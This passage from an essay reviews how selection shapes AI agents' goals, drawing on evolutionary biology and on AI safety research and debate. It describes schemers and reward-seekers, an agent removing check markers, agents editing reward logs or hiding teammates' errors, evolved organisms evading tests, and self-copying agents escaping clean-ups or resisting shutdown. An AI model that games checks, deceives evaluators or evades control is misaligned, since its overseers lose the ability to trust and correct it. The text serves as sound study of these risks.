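Altruism can even spread without selection in its favour. Jones and colleagues simulated microbes that grow more slowly but produce something that lowers the death rate of all nearby cells. They introduced one altruist into a selfish population and repeated this 100,000 times. With plenty of nutrients, the altruist's descendants took over in about 0.004% of runs, far below the 0.6% expected from chance. With a tenth of the nutrients, they took over in 4.4%, close to the 5.8% expected from chance. The starved populations were so small that drift nearly cancelled the disadvantage of growing more slowly.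 Anyone who finds restraint in a small population of agents should therefore check whether chance could explain it.

### What gets copied in artificial agents

People can copy an artificial agent in pieces or as part of something larger, and the choice affects which exploits spread:

| What selection copies | What can differ between copies | Exploit that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Habits throughout the network | Looking good in the tests that decide which version survives |
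| Prompt | Written instructions | Wording that earns a good score cheaply, such as an order to stay silent |
| Scaffold (the code around a model) | Tools, logs and checks | Edits that remove or mislead a check |
| Team | The mix of agents and how they divide work | Covering up one another's mistakes, or pushing costs onto other teams |
| Product line | Models, prices, interfaces and sales methods | Keeping customers by making it hard to leave |

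The outcomes listed for prompts and scaffolds have already occurred, in the arithmetic market and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent removed the markers that a check relied on. The outcomes listed for teams and product lines are predictions from the same logic.

Suppose a company runs teams of five support agents and copies the individual agents that close the most tickets. This favours agents that take the easy tickets and leave the hard ones to their teammates. If the company copies whole teams instead, taking the easy tickets no longer helps, because the team still has to deal with the hard ones. But a team does very well if all its members close tickets without solving the customers' problems. Selecting at a higher level removes one exploit but leaves room for another, which may be harder to catch because no teammate has a reason to report it.

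The usual obstacles to selection among groups are also much weaker for software. Animal groups turn over slowly and copy themselves poorly, whereas an engineer can copy a team of agents exactly and replace it every hour. If all five members of a team use the same weights and prompt, they have no heritable differences, so selection cannot act within the team. This absence of selection within the group is Gardner's condition for groups that look designed to maximize their own fitness. The members of such a team could come to cooperate closely with each other while exploiting everyone outside it.

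The choice of unit can also undo a safeguard. Context swapping moved short-sighted learners between environments, so that a rival got the benefit of any sacrifice a learner made for its own future copies. This stopped the learners from cooperating with those copies. If the outer loop copied whole populations instead of individual learners, the rival would belong to the same unit, and selection could favour the sacrifice again.

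### Adapted lineages

A lineage can become well adapted even if none of its members optimizes anything. Selection can favour a trait that has no effect on how many offspring its carrier leaves, if it helps later descendants. Lewontin's example is the ratio of males to females. In a population with 20 males and 80 females, the average male has four times as many children as the average female, because every child has one father and one mother. A parent that produces sons has no more children than its neighbours, but it can expect more grandchildren. Genes for producing the rarer sex therefore spread until parents invest equally in both, without any parent needing to track the ratio.

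Something similar could happen to prompts. Suppose two prompts perform equally well, and a program rewrites each one twice per round. If 90% of the rewrites of prompt A still work, compared with 70% for prompt B, and their descendants keep the same rates, A will have about 12 times as many working descendants after ten rounds. Perhaps A's rewrites work more often just because A is laid out more clearly. The working agents in A's lineage perform no better than those in B's, so a developer who tests them individually will find no difference.

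A search for an optimizer inside such agents would not find one, because the adaptation is in how their designs change when they are copied. For the same reason, an agent's behaviour is an unreliable sign of what its lineage will do. Myxoma virus particles have no representation of the rabbit they are in, yet their lineages became milder, which kept rabbits alive for mosquitoes to bite.

### How new units arise

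Cells once lived alone, and many now live only as parts of animals and plants. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality. It is hard to explain because selection can't act on groups until they vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Explaining those abilities by selection among groups would be circular.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the surroundings can supply these abilities at first. For example, bacteria might live in a pond where only the surface has much oxygen, growing in mats around reeds. A mat that gets too heavy sinks and dies, and cells from another mat then settle on the empty reed. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved to make this happen. Rainey calls such an arrangement ecological scaffolding.

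Rainey reports a laboratory experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria that differed only in their fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose wells at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mix, the mixture lasted. Random choice applies no selection among wells, so comparing the two results separates the effect of selection among wells from that of selection among cells.

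The experimenters still had to keep choosing. Rainey expects that with enough time the bacteria would evolve interactions that preserve the mix without the experimenters' help, perhaps by sticking together. Such interactions do evolve in mathematical models, and groups continue to resemble their parents even after outside selection stops.

Humans and AI systems could become a unit in a similar way. Rainey imagines a law that gives every child an AI device containing a copy of what the parents' devices had learned. Human-device pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, even though the devices can't reproduce by themselves. Selection could make each partner more dependent on the other.

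Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls this an autogenic transition because one part of the new unit comes from within the other's lineage. The essay also describes two other routes. In one, AI systems become lineages that copy themselves and then form partnerships with humans, much as two microbes merged to form the ancestor of complex cells. In the other, large AI systems might last for a long time without reproducing and affect which people have children. That would change human evolution without creating a new unit, since no combination of human and AI would reproduce.

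Rainey warns that humans, though the older partner, may not end up in charge. One of the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell became the mitochondrion. It supplies the cell with energy, but it has lost most of its genes and the nucleus controls it. Once selection acts on the whole, which part came first makes no difference, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position.

Selection would act very slowly if AI systems were passed from parent to child. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations take roughly 900 years. An AI system would also change many times during one human generation, and if most of those changes came from its developer, children's systems would be no more like their parents' than like anyone else's. Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and applying it to families seems very speculative.

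Companies could change much faster. They already vary and compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that resemble them. Rainey suggests they could start to if a company's routines, knowledge, training and ways of making decisions became part of an AI system that someone could copy into a new business. Competition would then favour combinations of business and AI that reliably produce others like themselves, and those businesses would tend to hire and keep people who follow the system's routines. One could look for early signs by measuring whether businesses started from a copied system resemble their parent company more than they resemble its competitors.

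## When selection puts goals inside the agent

Three kinds of machinery could make a creature on the grid walk to the shore whenever it runs dry, and they differ in whether the creature has a goal:

- A *reflex* links a sensor reading directly to an action. Selection has tuned the link, and nothing in the creature represents what the action achieves.
- An *inherited evaluator* scores the creature's situation, perhaps giving a higher score for more water. A learning rule then strengthens whichever actions raised the score.
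- A *planner* predicts where several actions would lead before taking any of them, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

A planner has an internal goal, and so does a thermostat, even though it doesn't plan. A reflex has no internal goal. An evaluator is a borderline case because it contains a standard for what is good, but that standard affects the creature's actions only through what the creature has already learned.

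An evaluator's score is also a reward signal, so if selection produces agents with evaluators, those agents have a reward signal even though their designer didn't include one.

### When planning pays

Suppose each agent faces one task in its life, and success is worth 1 unit of fitness. A reflex suits the conditions of the previous generation. With probability f, conditions have changed since then and the reflex fails. A planner always succeeds, but its larger network and slower decisions reduce its fitness by c. Average fitness is 1 − f for the reflex and 1 − c for the planner, so planning spreads when f > c.

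If conditions change once every 50 generations, f is 0.02, and selection favors planning only if it uses up less than 2% of the task's value. But this assumes that selection retunes the reflex within a single generation, which is very favorable to reflexes. A trait with a 20% advantage, as in the earlier example, takes about 12 generations to spread from 10% of agents to half. If the old reflex keeps failing for 12 generations after each change, the chance that an agent is born into such a period is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Selection would then favor planning even if it used up 20% of the task's value.

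An evaluator can do better than either. Suppose it costs 0.03 to maintain, and after a change the agent spends a quarter of its life relearning the task and fails during that time. Its average payoff is 1 − f/4 − 0.03. If planning costs 0.10, the payoffs are:

| Chance that conditions have changed, f | Reflex | Inherited evaluator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
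| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, reflexes win when f is below 0.04, planners win when it is above 0.28, and evaluators win in between.

The evaluator and the planner share a weakness that the table leaves out. Both can adapt to changes in how to get something, but not to changes in whether it is worth getting. If the water became poisonous, both would still drink it because they inherited a preference for water.

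The payoffs also show only which traits would spread once they existed. The memoryless networks of Bejjani and colleagues could hardly have produced a planner, whatever the value of f. Language models, by contrast, can plan before selection starts, so a mutation only has to add a sentence to the prompt telling them to think ahead. The cost of planning is then mostly the price of the tokens. In the arithmetic market, charging for tokens favoured agents that skipped writing out their working.

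### Rewards that agents inherit

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulated world in which agents lived among plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned sensor readings into movements, and the evaluation network turned the same readings into a single number for how good the situation was. A learning rule made a move more likely in similar situations if the number rose after it, and less likely if the number fell. The evaluation network's weights never changed during the agent's life, so they acted as its innate goals. Mutation and selection set these weights, so Ackley and Littman did not decide what the agents should find good.

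Populations that both learned and evolved outlived the others, but Ackley and Littman gave no statistics, learning rates or code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population. They measured how long it took for every agent to die, and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps:

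| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random walk | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination of evolution and learning did best again, and the differences are too large to be chance. But adding inheritance to learning gained only 61 steps, and some of that gain may have come from inheriting a good action network rather than a good evaluator. Evolution without learning did worse than a random walk, probably in part because the 2,000-step limit leaves very few generations for selection. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents controlled by a short list of if-then rules instead of neural networks. For those agents, inheritance added 128 steps.

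These experiments show that selection can determine what an agent finds rewarding. *Learning and evolution*, a review of such work, also describes the possibility that agents evolve to generate their own reinforcement signals from sensory information. But Ackley and Littman supplied the evaluation network and the learning rule, and selection only set the weights. If a designer gives agents no way to learn, selection cannot shape what they find rewarding, at least until mutation can change how their networks work.

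#### Why the best reward may differ from fitness

Selection that can choose an agent's reward might not choose fitness itself, and Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed why in 2009. They searched through a large set of reward functions, let an agent learn under each one, and recorded the agent's fitness. In one of their worlds, food and water were in different places, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its fitness depended only on how much of its life it spent not hungry. The best reward functions nevertheless penalised thirst, because that helped the agent learn sooner how to stay fed.

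*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* adapts their definition of an optimal reward function:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns to maximise the reward R, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over what might happen. The best reward, R*, is the one that gives this particular learner the highest average fitness. A learner with unlimited time and foresight could use fitness as its reward. A real learner does better with rewards for things that happen often and early in life, such as drinking water.

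The formula gives a stable R* only if the environment is stable. When many agents learn and evolve together, each one changes the conditions for the rest, so R* keeps changing. Selection may slowly bring inherited rewards closer to fitness while the population's own behaviour widens the gap again.

#### Learning to ignore coins

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested what happens when an inherited reward becomes harmful. The simulated agents, called Ents, eat plants, mate and die, and they use reinforcement learning throughout their lives. They start with rewards that Bailey chose by trial and error, including 0.3 per unit of food, 1 for each child, and −1 for dying early. They also get 0.3 for picking up a coin, which is useless and takes time and energy to collect.

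The population was safe with a constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds. At 50 or more it always died out, because the Ents collected coins instead of eating and mating. Bailey then started populations at 10 coins and steadily increased the supply, which reached either 107 or 150 by the halfway point of the run and kept rising. In some runs, mothers could pass on altered rewards. If a mother had earned more from coins than expected for her age, her child inherited a slightly higher reward for coins. If she had earned less, the child inherited a slightly lower one. The same rule applied to food, children and several other items.

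| What could change | Survived the slower increase | Survived the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes for body and life cycle | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Populations that learned with fixed rewards survived about 50% longer but still died out, because better learners were still learning to collect coins. Where rewards could change, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations. These ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

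When Bailey made each coin give an Ent energy and a better chance of reproducing, the coin reward rose to its maximum of 1 and the food reward fell to 0.13 or less. All 12 of these populations survived. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations learned to avoid them in time, but a stronger poison killed all 12. Changing rewards across generations seems too slow for some emergencies. Letting genes evolve as well could be harmful, as the last row of the table shows.

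The mechanism is quite different from natural selection. All the Ents share one neural network for choosing actions, and its inputs, as Bailey lists them, don't include an Ent's own rewards. A low coin reward therefore can't make one Ent behave differently from its neighbours. An Ent that happens to collect few coins tends to have more children, and each child inherits a lower coin reward because of what happened to its mother. In the Price equation, most of the fall in coin reward probably belongs in the transmission term, where parents are weighted by how many children they have. Animals don't normally pass on their experience through their genes, but an engineer could easily give artificial agents a similar rule.

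Bailey chose the first rewards by hand, after considering and rejecting the option of evolving them from scratch. One of these rewards was for having children, so an Ent that seeks to reproduce is not evidence that selection gives agents the goal of copying themselves. The coins are better evidence of what selection adds, because Ents in different worlds came to value them highly or hardly at all, depending on whether they helped the Ents leave offspring.

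### Learned optimizers

The best-known account of how training could produce a planner is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call training the base optimizer. They call a network it produces a mesa-optimizer if the network itself searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The network's objective may differ from the one the trainer used to score it.

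The account applies to selection as well as gradient descent, because both depend on how a network behaves. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every test, they get the same scores. Suppose an outer loop scores cleaning robots by how little dirt a camera detects after they finish. A robot that plans to remove dirt and a robot that plans to leave no dirt in the camera's view could both score perfectly as long as the camera stays in place.

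Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is more likely to emerge when a system has to handle many different situations. Storing a good response for every situation takes a lot of room, whereas one search procedure can work out responses as needed. A preference for compact networks therefore also favors search, while penalties for slow decisions work against it because search takes time. Variety and slowness correspond to f and c in the toy model, since variety makes stored responses fail more often and slowness counts against planning.

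In 2019 people argued about whether trained networks would do anything like this. Language-model agents now write out plans and compare alternatives before they act, so search is no longer in doubt. It is much harder to establish what objective a model's plans ultimately serve and where that objective came from.

### Adaptations and fitness

Natural selection has already produced at least one species that plans. Humans plan for food, status, love, revenge and their children's schooling, but very few plan to maximise the number of copies of their genes. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that organisms in general carry out the adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than pursuing fitness itself. For example, the taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads many to soft drinks, and it persists even in people who know why it evolved.

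Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use human evolution as a warning about AI. Evolution selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how many copies of its genes an individual spreads through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Humans came to understand fitness but did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception. By analogy, an AI trained very hard on one objective need not pursue that objective, and the mismatch may only appear once the AI is capable enough to find new ways of pursuing its actual goals.

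The writer Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution selected humans for fitness. Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths, and 60% of their colour genes are pale. The breeder chooses which moths will mate, and 67.5% of the colour genes in the next generation are pale. If each chosen moth contributes 100 genes, each original pale gene leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark gene leaves 32.5. Pale genes are fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for paleness.

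In nature, the favoured trait can change and even reverse. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can kill their rivals. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the poison is a waste, and selection favours those that stop. Once few bacteria make the poison, the antidote is a waste too, and when most have lost it, the poison becomes useful again. Sotala concludes that we should compare human goals with the traits that selection actually favoured, such as caring for children, enjoying sex and seeking respect. Most people still have these goals. People limited family size long before modern contraception, often by infanticide. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had or wanted children.

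One critic replied with the example of sperm banks. A man could have hundreds of children by donating sperm, with little effort or expense, and the few men who do so show that it is possible. Almost no one else does, although many understand well what it would do for their genes. Another critic argued that people decide how to act on some drives, such as curiosity and altruism, almost entirely by reasoning. For most of history these drives could not produce a campaign to eradicate smallpox, but eventually they did. An AI with similarly abstract drives could change its behaviour just as suddenly when its circumstances changed, even if the drives stayed the same.

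Sotala accepts the modest warning that behaviour may depart, by some unknown amount, from what training favoured. The disagreement is about whether human history shows that the departure will be catastrophic. Human history probably doesn't show this, because it is a single case and people disagree even about how far humans have departed from what evolution favoured.

On the fourth reading of the main question, whether the agents' goal is survival or copying, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both hold that selection gave humans goals that correlated with leaving descendants, and seldom the goal of leaving as many as possible. Sotala's criticism is also consistent with the Price equation, in which fitness is only a count of copies.

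Sotala is more optimistic about AI partly because an engineer can keep the criterion constant. Someone who trains a network to recognise pictures doesn't start rewarding mistakes. This reason for optimism applies to a breeding programme with a fixed and accurate score, but not to worlds with implicit fitness, where selection can start favouring the opposite trait, as it does in the bacteria.

The human case may also be a better guide to selection across generations than to ordinary training. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour, whereas evolution shaped inherited drives and ways of learning, and each human brain learned the rest, much as Ackley and Littman's agents did. An outer loop that copies learning agents also combines selection across generations with learning within each agent.

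### Several motives behind one behaviour

The behavioral selection model, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, is a method for working out which motives selection could favour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains it with a causal diagram for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and the score a second model gives its answer. The two add up to its reward. Reward determines which patterns of computation gain influence over what the agent does after release, and that influence has further effects on the world.

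One can judge how fit a motive is by placing what it seeks on the diagram and asking whether seeking it would lead to selection. A reward-seeker aims for an immediate cause of selection, and a schemer aims for a distant consequence of selection. A kludge aims for several earlier causes, perhaps passing tests in one setting and flattering the second model in another. If they are competent enough, all three get the highest reward, and so does any other motive that produces the same actions.

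Some motives are fit only while the agent's abilities are limited. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. If the agent learns to edit the log file, it can raise the number without raising its actual reward, and the motive stops being fit.

For copied agents, the number of copies takes the place of influence after release. If a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge behave identically, they leave the same number of copies, and the covariance between motive and fitness is zero. Selection then doesn't change their relative odds, just as evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them. If mutation or earlier training produces a hundred kludges for every schemer, the ratio will be about the same after selection, apart from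 drift.

So a lot depends on what makes each motive common in the first place, and the considerations conflict. A single general motive may take fewer weights to store than a long list of special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. Many different distant aims would make an agent scheme, so there are many possible schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why being selected serves its aim, which is slower than acting on habit. A schemer could also lose its distant aim. If it only ever pursues reward during selection, nothing preserves the part of its network that represents what the reward is for, and it may end up simply wanting reward.

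*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motive so broadly that it fits any behaviour. An agent that closes every bracket it opens has a motive to close brackets. The paper presents this as an advantage, because goals and habits can then appear in the same diagram. But because even a reflex counts as a motive, the model is better for working out which goals would survive selection than for detecting goals. Survival is only one of the goals that selection can favour, and whenever the score is flawed, the motive the agent's developers intended may be less fit than other motives.

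The model also treats selection as happening all at once. In practice, an agent might try an exploit early on, get caught a few times and never try it again, even though a subtler version would later have worked. Its final motives would then depend on the order of events. In a later clarification, Mallen adds that the model leaves out the effect of an AI reflecting on its own aims, which might be the main cause of its motives. Mallen also expects ideas passed between AI systems to shape their motives, as culture shapes human ones. The model is therefore most useful for agents that do little reflecting or sharing of ideas, which includes most of the evolved agents that researchers have studied so far.

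### Why variety favours general motives

A kludge works well in situations the agent has met before. In a new situation, it may contain no suitable habit, while a more general motive can still lead to the right action if the agent understands the situation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that each new training environment therefore strengthens general motives at the expense of narrow ones. It compares this to language models, where training strengthens a rule of grammar more often than a memorised sentence because the rule helps with nearly all sentences.

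Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training episodes. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to be reinforced if the episodes are split evenly among ten environments, but only ten chances if they are split among 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment, such as seeking reward, has 10,000 chances in both cases.

The arithmetic concerns training, but the same logic applies to selection across generations if each generation faces different tests. Changing the tests has the same effect as a high f in the toy model, because habits that worked for an agent's parent may not work for the agent. Developers often vary their tests to stop agents from memorising them, which is usually good practice, but this may also give an agent more to gain from working out what each new test rewards.

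A general motive need not be a bad one. If every test reliably rewards doing what the user asked, an agent motivated to do that will succeed in all of them. Seeking reward has an advantage only in tests that reward something else. And if a developer uses only a few scoring methods, even across thousands of tasks, an agent may need only one narrow motive for each method rather than a general one.

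### Telling a goal from a reflex

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so the useful evidence comes from situations in which they would produce different behaviour. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. It evidently wasn't pursuing cheese, but it might have been pursuing the corner or just moving up and right out of habit. Telling these apart would take another test, such as blocking the usual route to the corner.

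Psychologists have a stricter test for animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, they pressed it less. They had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food. After much longer training, rats may keep pressing anyway, which suggests that pressing has become a habit. One animal can therefore have both goal-directed and habitual mechanisms for the same action.

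Similar tests could separate the three kinds of machinery in an artificial agent:

| Test | Reflex | Inherited evaluator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route to the outcome | Keeps trying the usual route | Finds another route by trial and error | Takes another route at the first attempt, if it knows of one |
| Switch off learning, then block the route | No difference | Never finds another route, except by chance | Still takes another route |
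| Reverse the value the agent gives to the outcome | Has no such value to reverse | Behaviour changes gradually | Behaviour changes at once |

The last test requires access to the agent's internals. It would be strong evidence if changing one stored value made the agent competently pursue a new outcome by routes it had never practised. A change in behaviour after removing part of the network isn't enough, because that would happen with a reflex too. The networks of evolved creatures are often small enough to make this test feasible, and researchers could run the first two tests on them without looking inside.

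Language models make behavioural tests harder to interpret. A model can describe a goal it doesn't act on, or behave differently when it recognises a test. Its training data also covers many situations that the model's designers consider new, so a plan that looks original may already appear in that data.

To find out whether an agent's goal is survival or copying, a tester has to separate that goal from what usually accompanies it. An agent that wants food and an agent that wants descendants will both eat, and they differ only when eating would mean fewer descendants. For AI systems, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model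 that wants to keep its influence should refuse, but so should a model that doesn't want to do harm, and a refusal doesn't show which of these motives the model has.

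## Whether human breeding differs from open competition

People decide which AI models to release, which prompts to reuse and which agents to switch off. Under Lewontin's three principles, a population evolves whether a drought or a dog breeder determines which animals survive, but the survivors may have different traits. A wolf that fights for food may leave more cubs than a timid one, whereas people often kill a dog that attacks them. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether selection acts on AI systems more as it does on wolves or on dogs.

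### The case for expecting selfish AI

The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, which argues that evolution could give the most influential future AI agents selfish tendencies. His argument depends on two claims. The first is that natural selection produces selfish behaviour except in special circumstances, such as when animals help relatives or trade favours, and that AI development lacks those circumstances. The second is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition will weaken the safety measures people would otherwise use to steer it.

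Competition can produce selfish AI even if nobody wants it. A company whose agent asks permission before every purchase may lose business to one whose agent buys without asking. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and predicts that those agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". The process could also reinforce itself, since selfish AI systems are more likely to take control away from people, which allows more selfishness. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition.

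AI systems easily satisfy Lewontin's principles, but those principles don't determine which traits will spread. To conclude that selfishness will spread, Hendrycks also has to show that competition rewards it.

### Selection by someone with a plan

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning, Lewontin's, includes dog breeding, and breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. The narrow meaning covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors, and the evidence that evolution makes creatures selfish comes from this kind of selection.

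Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they resemble the standard biological case. AI development differs from that case. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lineages mix. New versions may differ greatly from old ones, and engineers make changes for a reason. Most important for Boudry and Friederich, people choose which versions continue. Even if all the variation were random, a breeder who kept only docile animals would end up with docile ones.

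Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, such as a weapon that an army selects for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

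Hendrycks's argument, though, is about markets, where no single breeder is in charge. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. In both industries, customers, regulators and courts gave companies a financial reason to improve safety.

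The charge of switching meanings is correct, so Lewontin's principles alone don't show that AI will be selfish. The argument that human breeding will make AI docile is weaker, because a person who selects for one trait may be blind to all the others. Farmers who breed from the best layers in crowded cages can get violent hens they didn't want. Ofria planned a test for the organisms in Avida, and they evolved to stop replicating during it. If a company checks its agents for rudeness but never checks whether they exaggerate their successes, its selection on exaggeration is blind even though its selection on rudeness is deliberate.

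The comparison with airlines also depends on how visible the harm is. Crashes are widely reported, and passengers avoid airlines that have them, but a user may give a good rating to an agent that has convincingly misled them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same claim as Boudry and Friederich that people select AI for being useful, and concludes that this makes it sycophantic rather than domineering. The danger it describes is that AI will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. This supports Boudry and Friederich on domination, but also suggests that human choice can spread a trait that no developer intended.

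Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people choose between versions and hides its selfishness. They object that this argument is circular because such an AI must already be selfish. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but Avida's organisms evaded the test without any motive. Boudry and Friederich add that in a truly Darwinian version, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. Experiments can measure how much developers would miss.

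### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it did among Tierra's parasites. They argue that AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

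They also doubt that breeding is safe. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect human control over them, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. If abler variants tend to be harder to control, controllability will fall as a correlated response unless developers also select for it strongly enough to compensate. Neither side estimates the covariance between ability and controllability.

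In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that people have been making chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. But skill at choosing chess moves doesn't help a program copy itself or get around a restriction. An agent that writes code and logs in to servers can use the same skills to do its job and to evade its operators, so chess is a poor guide to how those two abilities covary in such agents.

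Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that any imperfect limit on reproduction will select for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running. In each round, every copy makes three new ones and stops running, and a clean-up then deletes 99% of the new copies. One of the million has a change that lets half of its offspring escape the clean-up. On average, the ordinary copies fall to 30,000, then 900, then 27, then fewer than one, while the variant's descendants grow to 1.5, 2.3, 3.4 and 5.1. The descendants outnumber the ordinary copies by the fourth round and keep multiplying.

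The same clean-up also reduces the supply of new variants. If it starts when there are only a thousand copies, and one copy in a million has the change, the chance that a resistant copy ever appears is about 0.4%. This example shows that imperfect control can work if it starts early, although the researchers say that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Imperfect control would work less well against agents that can rewrite their own code, because they don't need a chance mutation.

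Boudry accepts that clean-ups select for programs that evade them, and thinks someone will probably release self-copying AI eventually, by accident or on purpose. Boudry thinks the likely result is an arms race like the one with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a parasite usually needs its host, whereas a self-copying program might need only computers and electricity, and would compete with people for both. Boudry concedes in a note that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction, but expects well-behaved AI systems would help fight the escaped ones.

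*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there, but that many have thrived anyway. One commenter on Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. Docile AI might likewise stay docile for a while after escaping. How long would depend on the number of generations and on how strongly its new surroundings favoured other traits, and software can go through generations much faster than dogs.

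#### Many breeders at once

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability.

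Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do it with different aims. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a central programme. Different aims should also make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same direction. If some people breed addictive or malicious systems, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

Boudry is right that when humans do the selecting, there is someone to hold responsible, but this is less helpful for predicting which agents will spread. Suppose a thousand companies run agents. Some prefer formal agents and some prefer chatty ones, but all drop agents that cost too much. Across the population, the preferences about manner roughly cancel out, while cheaper agents leave more copies everywhere. Many independent breeders can therefore select strongly for a trait that none of them thinks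 of as a breeding goal.

### What a breeder can observe

Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments as a commentary in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give its copies 10 million tasks a day, there will be about 100 disasters a day.

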